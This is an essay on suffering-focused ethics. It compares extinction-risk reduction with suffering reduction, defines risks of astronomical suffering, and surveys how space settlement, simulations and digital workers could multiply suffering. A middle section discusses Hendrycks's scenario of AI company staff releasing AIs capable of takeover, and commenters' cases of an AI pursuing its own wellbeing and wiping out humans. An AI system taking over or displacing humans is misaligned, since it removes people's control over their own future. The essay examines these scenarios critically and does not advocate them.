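In an invented example, humanity has a 0.8 probability of surviving, and if it survives, the future will hold an expected 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. One project would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Another would reduce future suffering by a tenth without affecting anything else. If a unit of suffering counts k times as much as a unit of happiness, the first project is worth 0.01 × (10 − k) and the second 0.8 × 0.1 × k.

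| Exchange rate | One point less extinction risk | A tenth less suffering |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| k = 5 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| k = 20 | −0.1 | 1.6 |

The classical utilitarian slightly prefers to reduce extinction risk. At k = 5, survival is still good, but reducing suffering is eight times as valuable. At k = 20, preventing extinction does harm.

So a negative-leaning utilitarian can want humanity to survive and still think other work is more important. In this example, both hold for any k between about 1.1 and 10. The lower figure depends on how much each project can achieve. If the second group could reduce suffering by only a hundredth, its work would be worth 0.04 at k = 5, compared with 0.05 for preventing extinction, and the group's work would become more important only above about k = 5.6. The upper figure, at which survival becomes bad, would still be 10.

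The formula assumes that nothing suffers after humans are gone, but wild animals would probably still be around. Suppose they would have 0.5 units of suffering and no happiness, and that surviving humans would have prevented this. Survival then adds only 0.5 units of suffering on balance. At k = 20, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is now worth 0.01 × (10 − 20 × 0.5) = 0, so it no longer does harm. The cause of extinction also matters, because a hostile superintelligence might settle other star systems itself, whereas a pandemic would leave them unsettled.

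The conclusion of Mogensen's argument is that some suffering is so deep that no amount of wellbeing compensates for it. For people who accept this, no finite ratio of wellbeing to suffering is high enough, and they can welcome humanity's survival only if it prevents at least as much of this suffering as it causes.

### Lottery tickets

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A tiny share are utopias that almost any moral view would welcome. Others contain vast happiness and some serious suffering, like Omelas, and the worst contain more suffering than there has ever been. Making survival more likely buys more tickets without changing what is on them, so the more someone cares about suffering, the less attractive the lottery is.

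Imagine ten equally likely tickets:

- One has 60 units of happiness and no suffering.
- Eight have 5 units of happiness and 0.5 of suffering each.
- One has no happiness and 6 units of suffering.

As in the example above, a ticket has on average 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. Someone with k = 20 values it at 10 − 20 × 1 = −10 and doesn't want to buy it. But if she could replace the worst ticket with a blank, the average suffering would fall to 0.4, and a ticket would be worth 10 − 20 × 0.4 = 2. She would then want humanity to survive, even though she still thinks eight of the ten possible futures are worse than nothing.

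This is close to the Center on Long-Term Risk's advice that people who focus on suffering should work to ensure that as few tickets as possible contain "(astronomically) unpleasant surprises". Bostrom asks whether the great future will happen at all, while the Center asks what it will contain, and both questions are important because the future could be so large.

The two kinds of work can also make each other more valuable. At k = 5, halving the suffering in the invented example raises the value of reducing extinction risk by one percentage point from 0.05 to 0.075. Raising the probability of survival from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the value of cutting suffering by a tenth from 0.4 to 0.45, because the future in which the cut matters is more likely to exist. Someone with k = 20, however, has no reason to welcome the second result, since her work would do more good only because there would be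 more suffering to prevent.

Declining a lottery ticket harms no one, whereas extinction kills people who want to live. A ticket's numbers are also fixed when someone buys it, while a surviving civilisation can still improve its prospects. Althaus and Gloor accept a version of this point, since they think moral uncertainty gives even people who care strongly about suffering a reason to keep humanity's options open. The value of doing so depends on whether the people who later choose among those options will care about suffering.

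### Does the future have to be so large?

Bostrom and people who worry about s-risks both rely on the premise that the future could be enormous. If that premise is false, they may have reason to work on present problems instead.

One objection is that civilisation may not last. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% per century forever, we should expect about 100 more centuries, and avoiding one percentage point of risk today would be worth one century rather than 100,000. Bostrom's argument works only if the risk eventually falls to almost nothing. Settling many stars would lower the risk, since no earthquake or virus could reach them all, though a hostile superintelligence might. A short future would contain less suffering as well as less happiness, so this objection lowers the stakes for both sides without changing the ratio of happiness to suffering.

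Alien civilisations might also colonise much of space before we arrive. Bostrom doesn't look beyond the Virgo Supercluster because this possibility is harder to rule out for larger regions. If aliens would use the stars that we leave empty, humanity's survival only changes who uses them. A negative-leaning utilitarian would then have to compare our likely treatment of sentient beings with the aliens' treatment of them, which nobody knows anything about.

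With numbers this large, even tiny probabilities matter. On Bostrom's biological estimate, a billion years of settlement means 10<sup>30</sup> lives, so a donor who raises the chance of this by one in a trillion saves 10<sup>18</sup> lives in expectation. Many people distrust such calculations because nobody could measure an effect that small. If their objection is right, it applies equally to a claimed one in a trillion reduction in astronomical suffering.

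Other objections weaken the case for astronomical benefits but not the case for astronomical harms. If the value of happiness levels off as the total grows and the badness of suffering doesn't, settling more galaxies can't bring an astronomical benefit but can still do astronomical harm.

### Replacing humans with happy machines

Bostrom's calculation has recently become part of a dispute about the people who build AI. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity. Total utilitarians give equal weight to equal wellbeing, regardless of species. If AIs turn out to be sentient and get more pleasure than humans from each watt of power, giving AIs all the resources would maximize total wellbeing. Philosophers call this the "utility monster" problem, after a hypothetical being so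 good at turning resources into pleasure that utilitarians would have to give it everything.

Bostrom defined existential risk as a danger to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes more than humans. According to Hendrycks, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the danger to all such life, from "hx-risk", the danger to humans. If blissful AIs replaced humanity and settled the galaxies, it would be a complete catastrophe for humans, but a total utilitarian would count hardly any value as lost. Bostrom's numbers imply that simulated minds could outnumber biological humans by 10<sup>15</sup> to one, which supports this reading.

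Bostrom and Carl Shulman have discussed a compromise in which AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, this would reduce the future's value by about one ten-thousandth. By the logic of *Astronomical Waste*, she should accept the compromise if it reduced existential risk by more than 0.01 percentage points, for instance by making war between humans and AIs less likely. Hendrycks replies that nobody controls the future so precisely, and that if utilitarians had to choose between humans and AIs, they would almost certainly choose the AIs. He imagines a case in which the public votes to keep humans in control of society, but utilitarians at an AI company release AIs capable of taking over because they think human control would sacrifice too much future wellbeing.

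Hendrycks's argument about what the theory implies is stronger than his evidence about what people in the industry would do. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior. But someone can believe that without being a utilitarian. Hendrycks also lists friendships and marriages between senior staff at Anthropic and founders of effective altruism. These tell us little about anyone's willingness to risk extinction, and he concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse it. He quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, as saying that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI control with rule by one person, not with democracy.

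Hendrycks's argument targets utilitarians who weigh pleasure and suffering equally. If suffering gets more weight (a higher k), the case for replacing humans with AI can disappear. Suppose a human future would have 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and an AI future 1,000 units of happiness and 150 of suffering. At k = 1, the AI future is worth 850 and the human future 9. At k = 8, the human future is worth 2 and the AI future −200, so a negative-leaning utilitarian would side with Hendrycks. At k = 20, she would still prefer the human future, at −10, to the AI future, at −2,000. But she would prefer an empty universe to either, so someone who wants humanity to survive can't rely on her support.

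In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one commenter makes the related argument that a utilitarian can favour human survival and control because AIs might have no wellbeing, might have negative wellbeing, or might not create a flourishing future. This is a good reason for caution while we know so little about AI sentience. But better evidence could remove it, and Hendrycks wants a commitment to humanity that doesn't depend on how the evidence turns out.

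Another commenter says that even someone who wants a cosmos full of blissful AIs must first solve the alignment problem, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of anyone's wellbeing. So utilitarians and Hendrycks should both oppose reckless development. But a third participant points out that an AI with the goal of maximising its own wellbeing might succeed and wipe out humans in the process. Solving alignment would therefore settle the dispute only if the goal we gave the AI included our survival.

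A commenter also objects that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because he dislikes where it leads, and notes that slave owners would also have disliked impartiality's requirement that they free their slaves. This is a fair reply to the appeal to common sense, which has often excluded those who suffered most. But it doesn't address Hendrycks's complaint that a small group shouldn't gamble with everybody's future, which applies even if the group's moral theory is correct.

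As an alternative, Hendrycks (2026) proposes in *Eigenism* that we weight others' wellbeing by how closely connected they are to us, so that a parent may care more about her own child than about a stranger. The theory also contradicts the premise that a larger future matters more. In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a critique written before the September essay, Bentham's Bulldog explains that an eigenist divides a fixed amount of concern among individuals according to their similarity to her. Adding 10<sup>38</sup> people would only spread the same amount of concern among more people.

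This view blocks the argument for replacing humans with a vast number of AIs, at least if the AIs are unlike us. But Bentham's Bulldog shows that the view has bad implications when people suffer. If everyone alive is extremely miserable, it counts creating many slightly less miserable people as a great improvement, because they draw some of the concern away from those who are worse off. A classical utilitarian would say that creating them makes things much worse, and a negative-leaning utilitarian would say so even more strongly.

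Identical copies also share a single individual's portion of moral concern. Hendrycks uses this to explain why deleting 999 of an AI's 1,000 identical copies is more like closing browser tabs than like killing 999 people. Bentham's Bulldog replies that torturing a million copies of Bob would then be hardly any worse than torturing one. One can accept Hendrycks's claim about deletion without accepting this conclusion about torture. When a copy is painlessly deleted, the remaining copies still have everything it had, but when a million copies are in agony, one copy's agony does not relieve the others'.

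## What counts as a risk of astronomical suffering

A million copies of one person in agony would be an atrocity, but far too small to be a risk of astronomical suffering (s-risk). Even factory farming, which kills about 70 billion land animals a year according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), is too small. A note in Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) excludes it because an s-risk would have to exceed today's suffering by several orders of magnitude. Writers on the subject agree that the scale has to be enormous but disagree on what to compare it with.

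### Compared with the past or with the future

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering in astronomical amounts, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Althaus and Gloor originally used almost the same wording in their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. In the current version, they describe s-risks as events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means relative to the suffering we should expect in the future, counting only suffering that our actions can affect.

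The older definition sets a very low bar for a civilisation spread over many stars. Suppose that all suffering on Earth so far, including that of animals, equals the suffering in 10<sup>20</sup> horrible lives, and that "vastly exceeding" means a thousand times as much, or 10<sup>23</sup> horrible lives. Bostrom's supercluster could hold 10<sup>38</sup> simulated human lives per century, so it would meet the definition within a century if one life in 10<sup>15</sup> were horrible. That is equivalent to one horrible life among the combined populations of 125,000 Earths.

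Past suffering is also an odd standard for deciding which futures count as s-risks. If biologists discovered that ancient insects could suffer, Earth's history would contain far more suffering than we thought, and some possible futures would no longer count as s-risks even though nothing about them had changed. Parfit objected to average utilitarianism on similar grounds, arguing that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

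The newer definition avoids both problems. It counts an event as an s-risk if the suffering it would cause is a significant fraction of the expected future suffering that our actions can affect. If that expected total is 10<sup>28</sup> horrible lives, an event that causes 10<sup>23</sup> of them accounts for only one part in 100,000 and no longer counts. DiGiovanni, who adopts this definition, explains that the total includes only suffering over which Earth-originating intelligent life may have some control. Otherwise, miserable aliens in unreachable galaxies could make the total so large that nothing we did would seem significant.

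The drawback is that we can't tell whether something is an s-risk without forecasting the whole future. Two people might agree that an accident would create 10<sup>27</sup> horrible lives and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk, because one expects far more suffering from other sources.

A worse outlook also raises the amount of suffering needed for the label to apply. Suppose the main danger is a war that would cause 10<sup>30</sup> horrible lives. If the war has a 1% chance, it contributes 10<sup>28</sup> to E, and the accident's 10<sup>27</sup> is about a tenth of that. If the chance of war rises to 50%, the accident's share of E falls to about 0.2%, though it would harm just as many beings.

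Althaus and Gloor's wording leaves open how probability matters. Suppose E is 10<sup>28</sup> and some disaster would cause 10<sup>32</sup> horrible lives but has only a one in a billion chance. The disaster is 10,000 times as large as E, yet it contributes 10<sup>23</sup> expected horrible lives, or one part in 100,000 of E. The definition is about the suffering an event would cause, so this disaster seems to qualify. Someone deciding what to work on would care more about its expected contribution, which is tiny.

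The newer wording also omits "severe", perhaps by accident. DiGiovanni restores the idea with "intense involuntary" suffering, though he says in a note that being involuntary isn't essential to the definition.

Both definitions are still in use. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes a version of the older one.

### S-risks and existential risks

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts risks on a grid by scope, from a single person to almost all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible to endurable to crushing. Losing a hair is personal and imperceptible, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and crushing. Existential risks are in the corner for crushing harms to all or almost all future generations. Beyond that corner, Bostrom adds a "cosmic" row and a "hellish" column,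 both in brackets, and leaves them empty. He explains in a note that some states may be much worse than death, but that he won't explore the possibility.

Sotala and Gloor fill in the hellish column, which Bostrom left empty. Their entry for one person is extended torture followed by death, and their entry for everyone is a "global hellscape". As evidence that there are fates worse than death, they cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom considered needing a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed worse than death. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, as Sotala and Gloor acknowledge, and might have found them more bearable than they expected. People who choose euthanasia are better evidence, because they know what their lives are like. Sotala and Gloor take Bostrom's empty column to imply that extinction is the worst outcome, but his note allows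 for worse ones.

In *S-risks*, the text of his 2017 talk, Daniel places s-risks in the corner of the grid where scope and severity are both greatest. This is why he calls them the worst existential risks. Extinction would remove everything valuable from humanity's future, whereas an s-risk could fill the universe with things that are bad in themselves. He introduces the subject with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man speeds up time for Greta, an uploaded human mind, so that she endures months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. Her fate is severe but isn't an s-risk, because it happens only to her.

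If s-risks have the largest possible scope and severity by definition, they are trivially the worst risks. But Daniel also gives the older definition, which requires only a huge amount of suffering, even if almost everyone else is happy. This doesn't fit easily into Bostrom's grid, because he calls a risk local if it affects a region or a distinct group. In a large enough civilisation, the misery of a trillion trillion beings would therefore count as local.

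Daniel later qualified his claim. If a quarter of the universe were filled with suffering and three quarters with happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could see this as humanity fulfilling its potential. On that view, the outcome would be an s-risk but not an existential risk.

Althaus and Gloor give a more extreme example, an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that contains 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones. They call this an s-risk but not an existential risk. There would be one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, or less than one on a planet with Earth's present population. They admit that the future would fall slightly short of its potential, since the unhappy beings could have been happy. If each happy being counts as +1 and each unhappy being as −1, making the unhappy ones happy would add 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to a total of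 about 10<sup>35</sup>, an improvement of two parts in ten billion.

Whether they are right depends on the exchange rate k. The future is worth 10<sup>35</sup> − k × 10<sup>25</sup>, so at k = 1,000 the unhappy beings reduce its value by one part in ten million. At k = 10<sup>10</sup> they cancel all of it, and for someone who gives the unhappy beings' suffering lexical priority, the future is worse than nothing. People who hold either of the last two views would have to say that the event drastically curtails humanity's potential.

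The example also fits the older definition better than the one Althaus and Gloor now use. If we expect 10<sup>28</sup> horrible lives, 10<sup>25</sup> more would add only a thousandth, which is hardly significant.

The relation between the two concepts therefore depends on what humanity's potential is. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala says that s-risks are a subset of existential risks if our potential is a civilisation of happy people in which nobody ever has to suffer. Bostrom allows for something similar in one of his four classes of existential risk, "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way. He suggests in a note that if helping wild animals is an important value, a mature civilisation that failed to help them could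 belong in this class.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define existential catastrophes by lost potential or lost expected value. The choice matters for s-risks. If a cruel regime took power and made a terrible future much more likely, while a wonderful one remained possible, the expected value of the future would fall, perhaps drastically, but its potential would be intact.

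### Types of outcomes and causes

Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcomes:

- In an **astronomical suffering outcome**, a fraction of the population at some time experiences hellish suffering, and there is enough of it to overwhelm all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a **net suffering outcome**, more people at some time have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- In a **pan-generational net suffering outcome**, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

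In the podcast, Sotala illustrates the astronomical kind of suffering risk with one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people. He considers this closer to a global catastrophe than to an existential one, though worse than the catastrophes people usually have in mind.

A net suffering outcome can be temporary. Suppose a colony has three billion miserable settlers and one billion happy ones in its first century, and then ten billion happy people and no miserable ones in each of the next hundred centuries. The first century is a net suffering outcome, but the colony's whole history isn't a pan-generational net suffering outcome.

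Sotala and Gloor think that classical utilitarians might accept astronomical and net suffering outcomes to get even more happiness, but would always want to avoid pan-generational ones. They base this on counting each happy life as +1 and each unhappy life as −1, which ignores how long people live and how strongly they feel.

Suppose a colony always has 60 happy people, who live to 100, and 40 unhappy people, who die at 10 and are immediately replaced by other unhappy people. In a century, the colony has 60 happy lives and 400 unhappy ones. That makes it a pan-generational net suffering outcome, even though happy people are always in the majority. But the century contains 6,000 years of happiness and 4,000 of unhappiness. If these are equally intense, a classical utilitarian would be glad that the colony exists.

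The colony has only 100 inhabitants at a time, so it also shows that the two net outcomes can be small. Sotala and Gloor include them because a world with more misery than happiness could be worse than extinction.

Baumann classifies s-risks by cause. In *incidental* s-risks, suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal, as in factory farming. In *agential* s-risks, someone deliberately causes harm, for instance out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. In *natural* s-risks, suffering occurs without any powerful agent being involved, as it would if wild animals were starving on many planets. If humans had brought the animals there, Baumann would call the s-risk incidental.

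Baumann treats threats as agential, although someone who carries out a threat may take no pleasure in it. One way to distinguish agential from incidental suffering is to ask whether the plan would still work without the suffering. A factory farmer would lose nothing if his hens stopped feeling pain, whereas a blackmailer who threatened to torture beings that feel nothing would have no leverage. Experiments are harder to classify. Baumann considers them incidental, but a scientist who studies pain may need her subjects to feel some.

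Natural suffering may already be happening, and Baumann admits that "risk" may be the wrong word if it is. It is still uncertain whether anyone will help. DiGiovanni says that natural s-risks could result if future civilisations do not make it a priority to reduce unnecessary suffering.

Baumann doesn't claim that his examples are the most likely s-risks. He thinks that together they might be only a small fraction of all s-risks, because others may be as hard for us to foresee as the atomic bomb was for medieval scholars.

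### Four possible futures

The definitions can give different answers about the same future. Suppose again that the older one requires 10<sup>23</sup> horrible lives, and that the expected suffering we can affect is 10<sup>28</sup> horrible lives. Consider:

- **The happy galaxy.** 10<sup>32</sup> beings flourish, while 10<sup>24</sup> have horrible lives.
- **The small world.** After a catastrophe, ten million people live underground in constant agony. This goes on for 20 generations until humanity dies out.
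- **The uncomfortable galaxy.** 10<sup>32</sup> beings feel mild discomfort all their lives, as if their shoes were too tight, and nobody is ever happy or in severe pain. Each life contains a thousandth as much suffering as a horrible one.
- **The distant galaxy.** Humanity thrives, but in a galaxy that nobody from Earth can ever reach, wild animals have 10<sup>30</sup> horrible lives.

| Future | S-risk on the older definition? | S-risk on the newer definition? | Existential catastrophe for a classical utilitarian? |
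|---|---|---|---|
| Happy galaxy | Yes | No | No |
| Small world | No | No | Yes |
| Uncomfortable galaxy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Distant galaxy | Yes | No | No |

The definitions agree only about the small world, where all 200 million lives are as bad as can be. That is far too few lives for either definition, even though the small world is both a net and a pan-generational net suffering outcome. *Question about terminology for lesser X-risks and S-risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what to call such risks when the stakes are lower. "Hellscape" would suit the small world. The choice of word makes no difference to how bad it is, and a person who could prevent only one of the small world and the misery in the happy galaxy would still have to compare the numbers.

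The uncomfortable galaxy counts as an s-risk on the newer definition only because that definition doesn't require severe suffering. Its discomfort adds up to as much suffering as 10<sup>29</sup> horrible lives, ten times the expected total. Someone who thinks no amount of mild discomfort is as bad as torture would want "severe" back in the definition. Even someone who thinks discomfort adds up might want it back, since the term is meant to pick out the kind of future people fear most.

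The newer definition handles the distant galaxy example better. Baumann puts s-risks that nobody can influence in a separate category and calls such suffering lamentable but not worth our attention or effort.

### Is almost every large future an s-risk?

The happy galaxy example is the most serious problem for the older definition. Only one being in 100 million there has a horrible life, a far lower proportion than any society on Earth has achieved. If this counts as an s-risk, so does almost every future with a large population, and the only sure way to avoid s-risks is to keep the population small.

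One could reply that this is true. The happy galaxy contains 10,000 times as much suffering as we have assumed for Earth's entire history, and the happiness of the others doesn't make it easier to bear. A person with a threshold view might add that a civilisation shouldn't expand until it can prevent such lives altogether. But this reply is about what we should do, and most people who object to the definition can agree that the suffering is terrible while still objecting to using one word for both the happy galaxy and a galaxy full of torture.

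The breadth of the term can also lead to a bad argument. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of settling space, and 90% of the resulting futures would contain at least 10<sup>23</sup> horrible lives, but only 1% would contain more misery than happiness. The probability of an s-risk is then 45%, and the probability of a future with more misery than happiness is 0.5%. Someone who says that s-risks are worse than extinction and have a 45% chance of happening is combining the probability of any s-risk with a severity that applies only to the futures with more misery than happiness.

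Published estimates are hard to compare for the same reason. Sotala and Gloor write that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as extinction, while DiGiovanni says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Both could be right, since DiGiovanni is talking only about the worst ones. Daniel warns against the related mistake of concluding that we should prevent s-risks first because they are the worst risks. We would also need to know how likely they are, how much we can do about them and how many people are already working to prevent them.

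The newer definition excludes the happy galaxy, but only if we expect much more suffering elsewhere. If E were 10<sup>24</sup> instead of 10<sup>28</sup>, the galaxy's miserable minority would be as large as the expected total, and the happy galaxy would count as an s-risk again. It would be simpler to state how much severe suffering and how much happiness a future would contain. Sotala and Gloor's three outcomes are a step in this direction, because they separate futures that are bad on balance from those that merely contain a great deal of suffering.

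### Does the concept assume that suffering matters more?

Knutsson points out that "risk" and "disaster" are evaluative words. Calling something a disaster implies that it is very bad, but a classical utilitarian doesn't think the happy galaxy is bad, since its happiness outweighs its suffering many times over. Knutsson thinks mixed outcomes like this should count as risks or disasters, and says that writers on s-risks generally include them.

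A classical utilitarian can accept this usage without giving suffering extra weight. Doctors speak of the risks of an operation even when they are sure that the patient should have it, meaning only that something bad might happen. Similarly, Bostrom counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, while allowing that some theories of value might regard particular extinctions as relatively benign.

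The concept of a risk of astronomical suffering (s-risk) assumes only that suffering is bad, other things being equal, and that more of it is worse. Even people who don't add up welfare may have reasons to worry about s-risks. Sotala and Gloor give the example of a mind that suffers enormously and cannot escape, which could violate a right to meaningful autonomy.

Using the label to rank futures brings in a suffering-focused ethic. Happiness isn't part of either definition, so no amount of it can stop a future from being an s-risk. Suppose we could choose between the happy galaxy and a future with 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> horrible lives and no happy ones. On the older definition, only the happy galaxy is an s-risk, because the alternative falls just below the threshold of 10<sup>23</sup>. A classical utilitarian would still choose the happy galaxy, and so would a negative-leaning utilitarian unless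 her k was around 100 million or more.

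## How a spacefaring civilisation could multiply suffering

Settling a galaxy could create vast numbers of horrible lives even if nobody wanted that. Suppose people, or descendants who share most of our values, keep control of the future and settle other planets. They might take wild animals with them, run simulations whose inhabitants feel pain, or copy the most productive digital workers, however miserable those workers are. Some settlers might also be deliberately cruel or go to war with each other. Each of these dangers has a precedent on Earth. Factory farming is the precedent usually cited for unintended suffering.

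### Factory farming and lazy consumers

People killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, according to DiGiovanni. (Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate of 68 billion for 2012 from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization.) The human population only about doubled over the same period. This growth in killing didn't require anyone to be cruel. A farmer who crowds twice as many chickens into a shed can sell them at a lower price, and customers who see that price don't see how the chickens live, so her competitors have to do the same or lose customers.

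Ben West (2017) draws a hopeful conclusion from this. In an essay that Sotala and Gloor discuss, he says that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". They buy meat from factory farms because it is the easiest meat to get, so if meat grown from cell cultures became cheaper, they would switch to it and the farms would close. Machines have reduced the demand for forced labour in a similar way. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) thinks that settling space would speed up the switch to cultured meat. Raising cows, pigs and chickens in a space colony would be impractical, so settlers who wanted meat would have a strong reason to improve the cultured kind.

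West's argument applies where suffering contributes nothing to the product. A chicken's mind adds nothing to the meat, and the feed that keeps the rest of the bird alive costs money, so a manufacturer who grows only muscle could eventually undercut the farmer. The argument gives no reason for optimism where distress helps to make the product, or where removing it would cost extra. Farming would also continue until the technology arrived, and at 70 billion animals a year, a delay of fifty years would mean 3.5 trillion more animals.

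### Wildlife on other planets

Terraforming a planet means changing its atmosphere and temperature until life from Earth can survive there. Tomasik (2014) cites a review by M. J. Fogg, who considers animals on Mars a distant but possible prospect. Even the early stages would be useful, because a thicker atmosphere would shield settlers from cosmic rays and reduce their need for pressure suits.

Directed panspermia, sending microbes to lifeless planets and letting them evolve, would be much easier. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested in 1973 that aliens might have started life on Earth this way. They calculated that a ship travelling at a thousandth of the speed of light could have arrived from elsewhere in the galaxy within 100 million years. Michael Mautner and Greg Matloff proposed in the 1970s that humans might do the same, according to the spaceflight website Centauri Dreams. Mautner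 later argued for maximising the amount of life, which he measures in kilograms multiplied by years. By this measure, a tonne of starving deer counts the same as a tonne of algae over the same period. He adds that the quality of future life matters too, but his unit doesn't include it.

Supporters of directed panspermia have considered the ethics of disturbing other planets. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014) recommends sending microbes only to planets that show no chemical signs of life. This protects any existing alien life, but it does nothing to prevent suffering among animals that might evolve from the microbes.

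One reason to expect those animals to suffer is that most of their young may die early. In a fish population of stable size, an average of two offspring per pair survive to breed. If a pair produces 10,000 eggs, the other 9,998 offspring die first, many of them soon after hatching, from hunger, disease or predators. If newly hatched fish can suffer, the typical life in such a species may consist of little besides an early and painful death. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues that natural selection would probably produce pain elsewhere too, because pain is very effective at keeping animals away from danger. A thousand planets with histories like Earth's would contain a thousand times as much suffering as Earth has had.

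Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, think this picture is too grim. Predators usually kill quickly, because prey that stays alive might escape. Severe injuries may not hurt at the time. Rats that have just met a cat are less sensitive to pain, unless a drug blocks their natural opioids. Constant fear would damage an animal's health, so evolution should limit it. Even when a death is slow, a quarter of an hour of agony is brief compared with years of ordinary life. Browning and Veit say it is plausible that most wild animals have good lives, but that nobody has collected the data to settle the question.

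Their point about duration doesn't apply to a fish that starves two days after hatching, since it has no years of ordinary life to set against its death. Browning and Veit also deny that producing many short-lived young must involve a lot of suffering, but this depends heavily on how much such young animals can feel. Theoretical models don't settle the question either. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a model of evolution to argue that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. Groff's *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?* presents joint work with Ng that corrects an error in the model, and the corrected version no longer favours either answer. A high death rate isn't decisive, partly because intense feelings probably use energy, so evolution might make a very common kind of failure less painful.

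Even if enjoyment in nature exceeds suffering by a fifth, anyone who gives suffering more than 1.2 times the weight of happiness would still rather leave new planets lifeless.

*To seed or not to seed* (Soryl and Sandberg, 2025) calls for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia until we can predict its long-term results. We might be unable to undo the seeding, and countries don't coordinate their use of the technology. Sandberg's separate essay, *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, warns that we can't wait too long because we are under "cosmic time pressure". But even a delay of a thousand years would be short compared with the billions of years that life on a seeded planet might last, and we could still send microbes afterwards.

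Tomasik himself doubts that wildlife will be the main problem. He expects terraforming to take at least thousands of years, and digital minds as capable as ours to arrive within a few hundred. Digital minds wouldn't need breathable air, and they could run on the starlight that misses every planet. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. DiGiovanni points out that people who value untouched nature for its own sake might still insist on real forests and real animals. Wildlife may account for only a small part of the suffering possible in space, but the danger from it doesn't depend on whether computers can feel anything.

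### Simulated worlds

Computers could also run simulations of animals and people. For example, a civilisation that wants to know whether it is likely to meet hostile aliens could simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to see which ones produce intelligent life. If the simulations are detailed enough, the creatures in them might be conscious, and many generations would starve or be eaten before anything intelligent appeared. DiGiovanni thinks the scientists running the simulations might leave this suffering in because removing it would distort the results or take effort. Scientists already do painful experiments on animals, and some have experimented on people without their consent.

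Entertainment is another possible motive. Tomasik imagines nature lovers exploring a virtual copy of ancient Earth, with animals that have lifelike digital brains. Even a simulated living room might include a fly caught in a spider's web. Computer game players routinely kill thousands of characters, and few people mind because the characters feel nothing. Sotala and Gloor worry about future games whose characters can feel. West also considers this possible, despite his optimistic argument about laziness.

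If each player kills 1,000 characters a day and each character exists for ten minutes, about seven characters per player exist at any given moment. A billion players would therefore keep roughly seven billion characters in existence, nearly as many as there are people on Earth. This would be appalling if the characters suffered, but it would become astronomical only if the games spread to a very large number of worlds or used many more characters.

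All this assumes that a computer program can be conscious, and that useful or entertaining programs would be. The second assumption is easier to doubt. An epidemiologist can forecast an epidemic by treating each person as a dot with a certain chance of infection. A goblin in a game only has to scream convincingly, not feel pain. A program that only imitates suffering would probably need less computing power than one that feels it, so developers who took the easiest route would create less suffering.

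But some people wouldn't be satisfied with actors. A psychologist who wants to know how lonely people behave may need to simulate loneliness itself, and Tomasik suggests that some environmentalists might value a simulated wilderness even if no one visited it. A player who wants a companion she can talk to for years might also create a mind without meaning to. The amount of suffering would depend on how common such uses are and on whether people notice that their simulations can suffer. This may be hard to notice, because a simulation that suffers would look the same on the screen as a good actor.

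### Productive but unhappy workers

Digital minds could also do most of a civilisation's work. If engineers learn to upload a human brain, so that a copy of the person's mind runs on a computer, a company could copy its best worker a million times. Its competitors would then need workers who produce as much for the same electricity. Bostrom (2014) points out that we can't be sure the most productive minds would be happy. In a passage that Sotala and Gloor quote, he asks the reader to imagine running on a steep treadmill when the next break, which will also be the runner's death, is 49 years away.

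Even a small advantage can be enough for misery to spread. If a company with anxious workers grows 1% faster each year than an equally large company with contented ones, it will be about 20,000 times as large after a thousand years. This can happen even if no manager prefers anxious workers, because the companies that happen to use them outgrow the others.

The economist Robin Hanson (2016) also expects uploads to spend most of their time working, but thinks they would generally be happy. Sotala and Gloor object that it would be a lucky coincidence if what is profitable were also good for the workers. It might be less of a coincidence than they suggest, since miserable people often work badly, quit or sabotage their employers. However, an upload may be unable to quit, and an employer could restart it every morning from a copy that is still fresh and willing.

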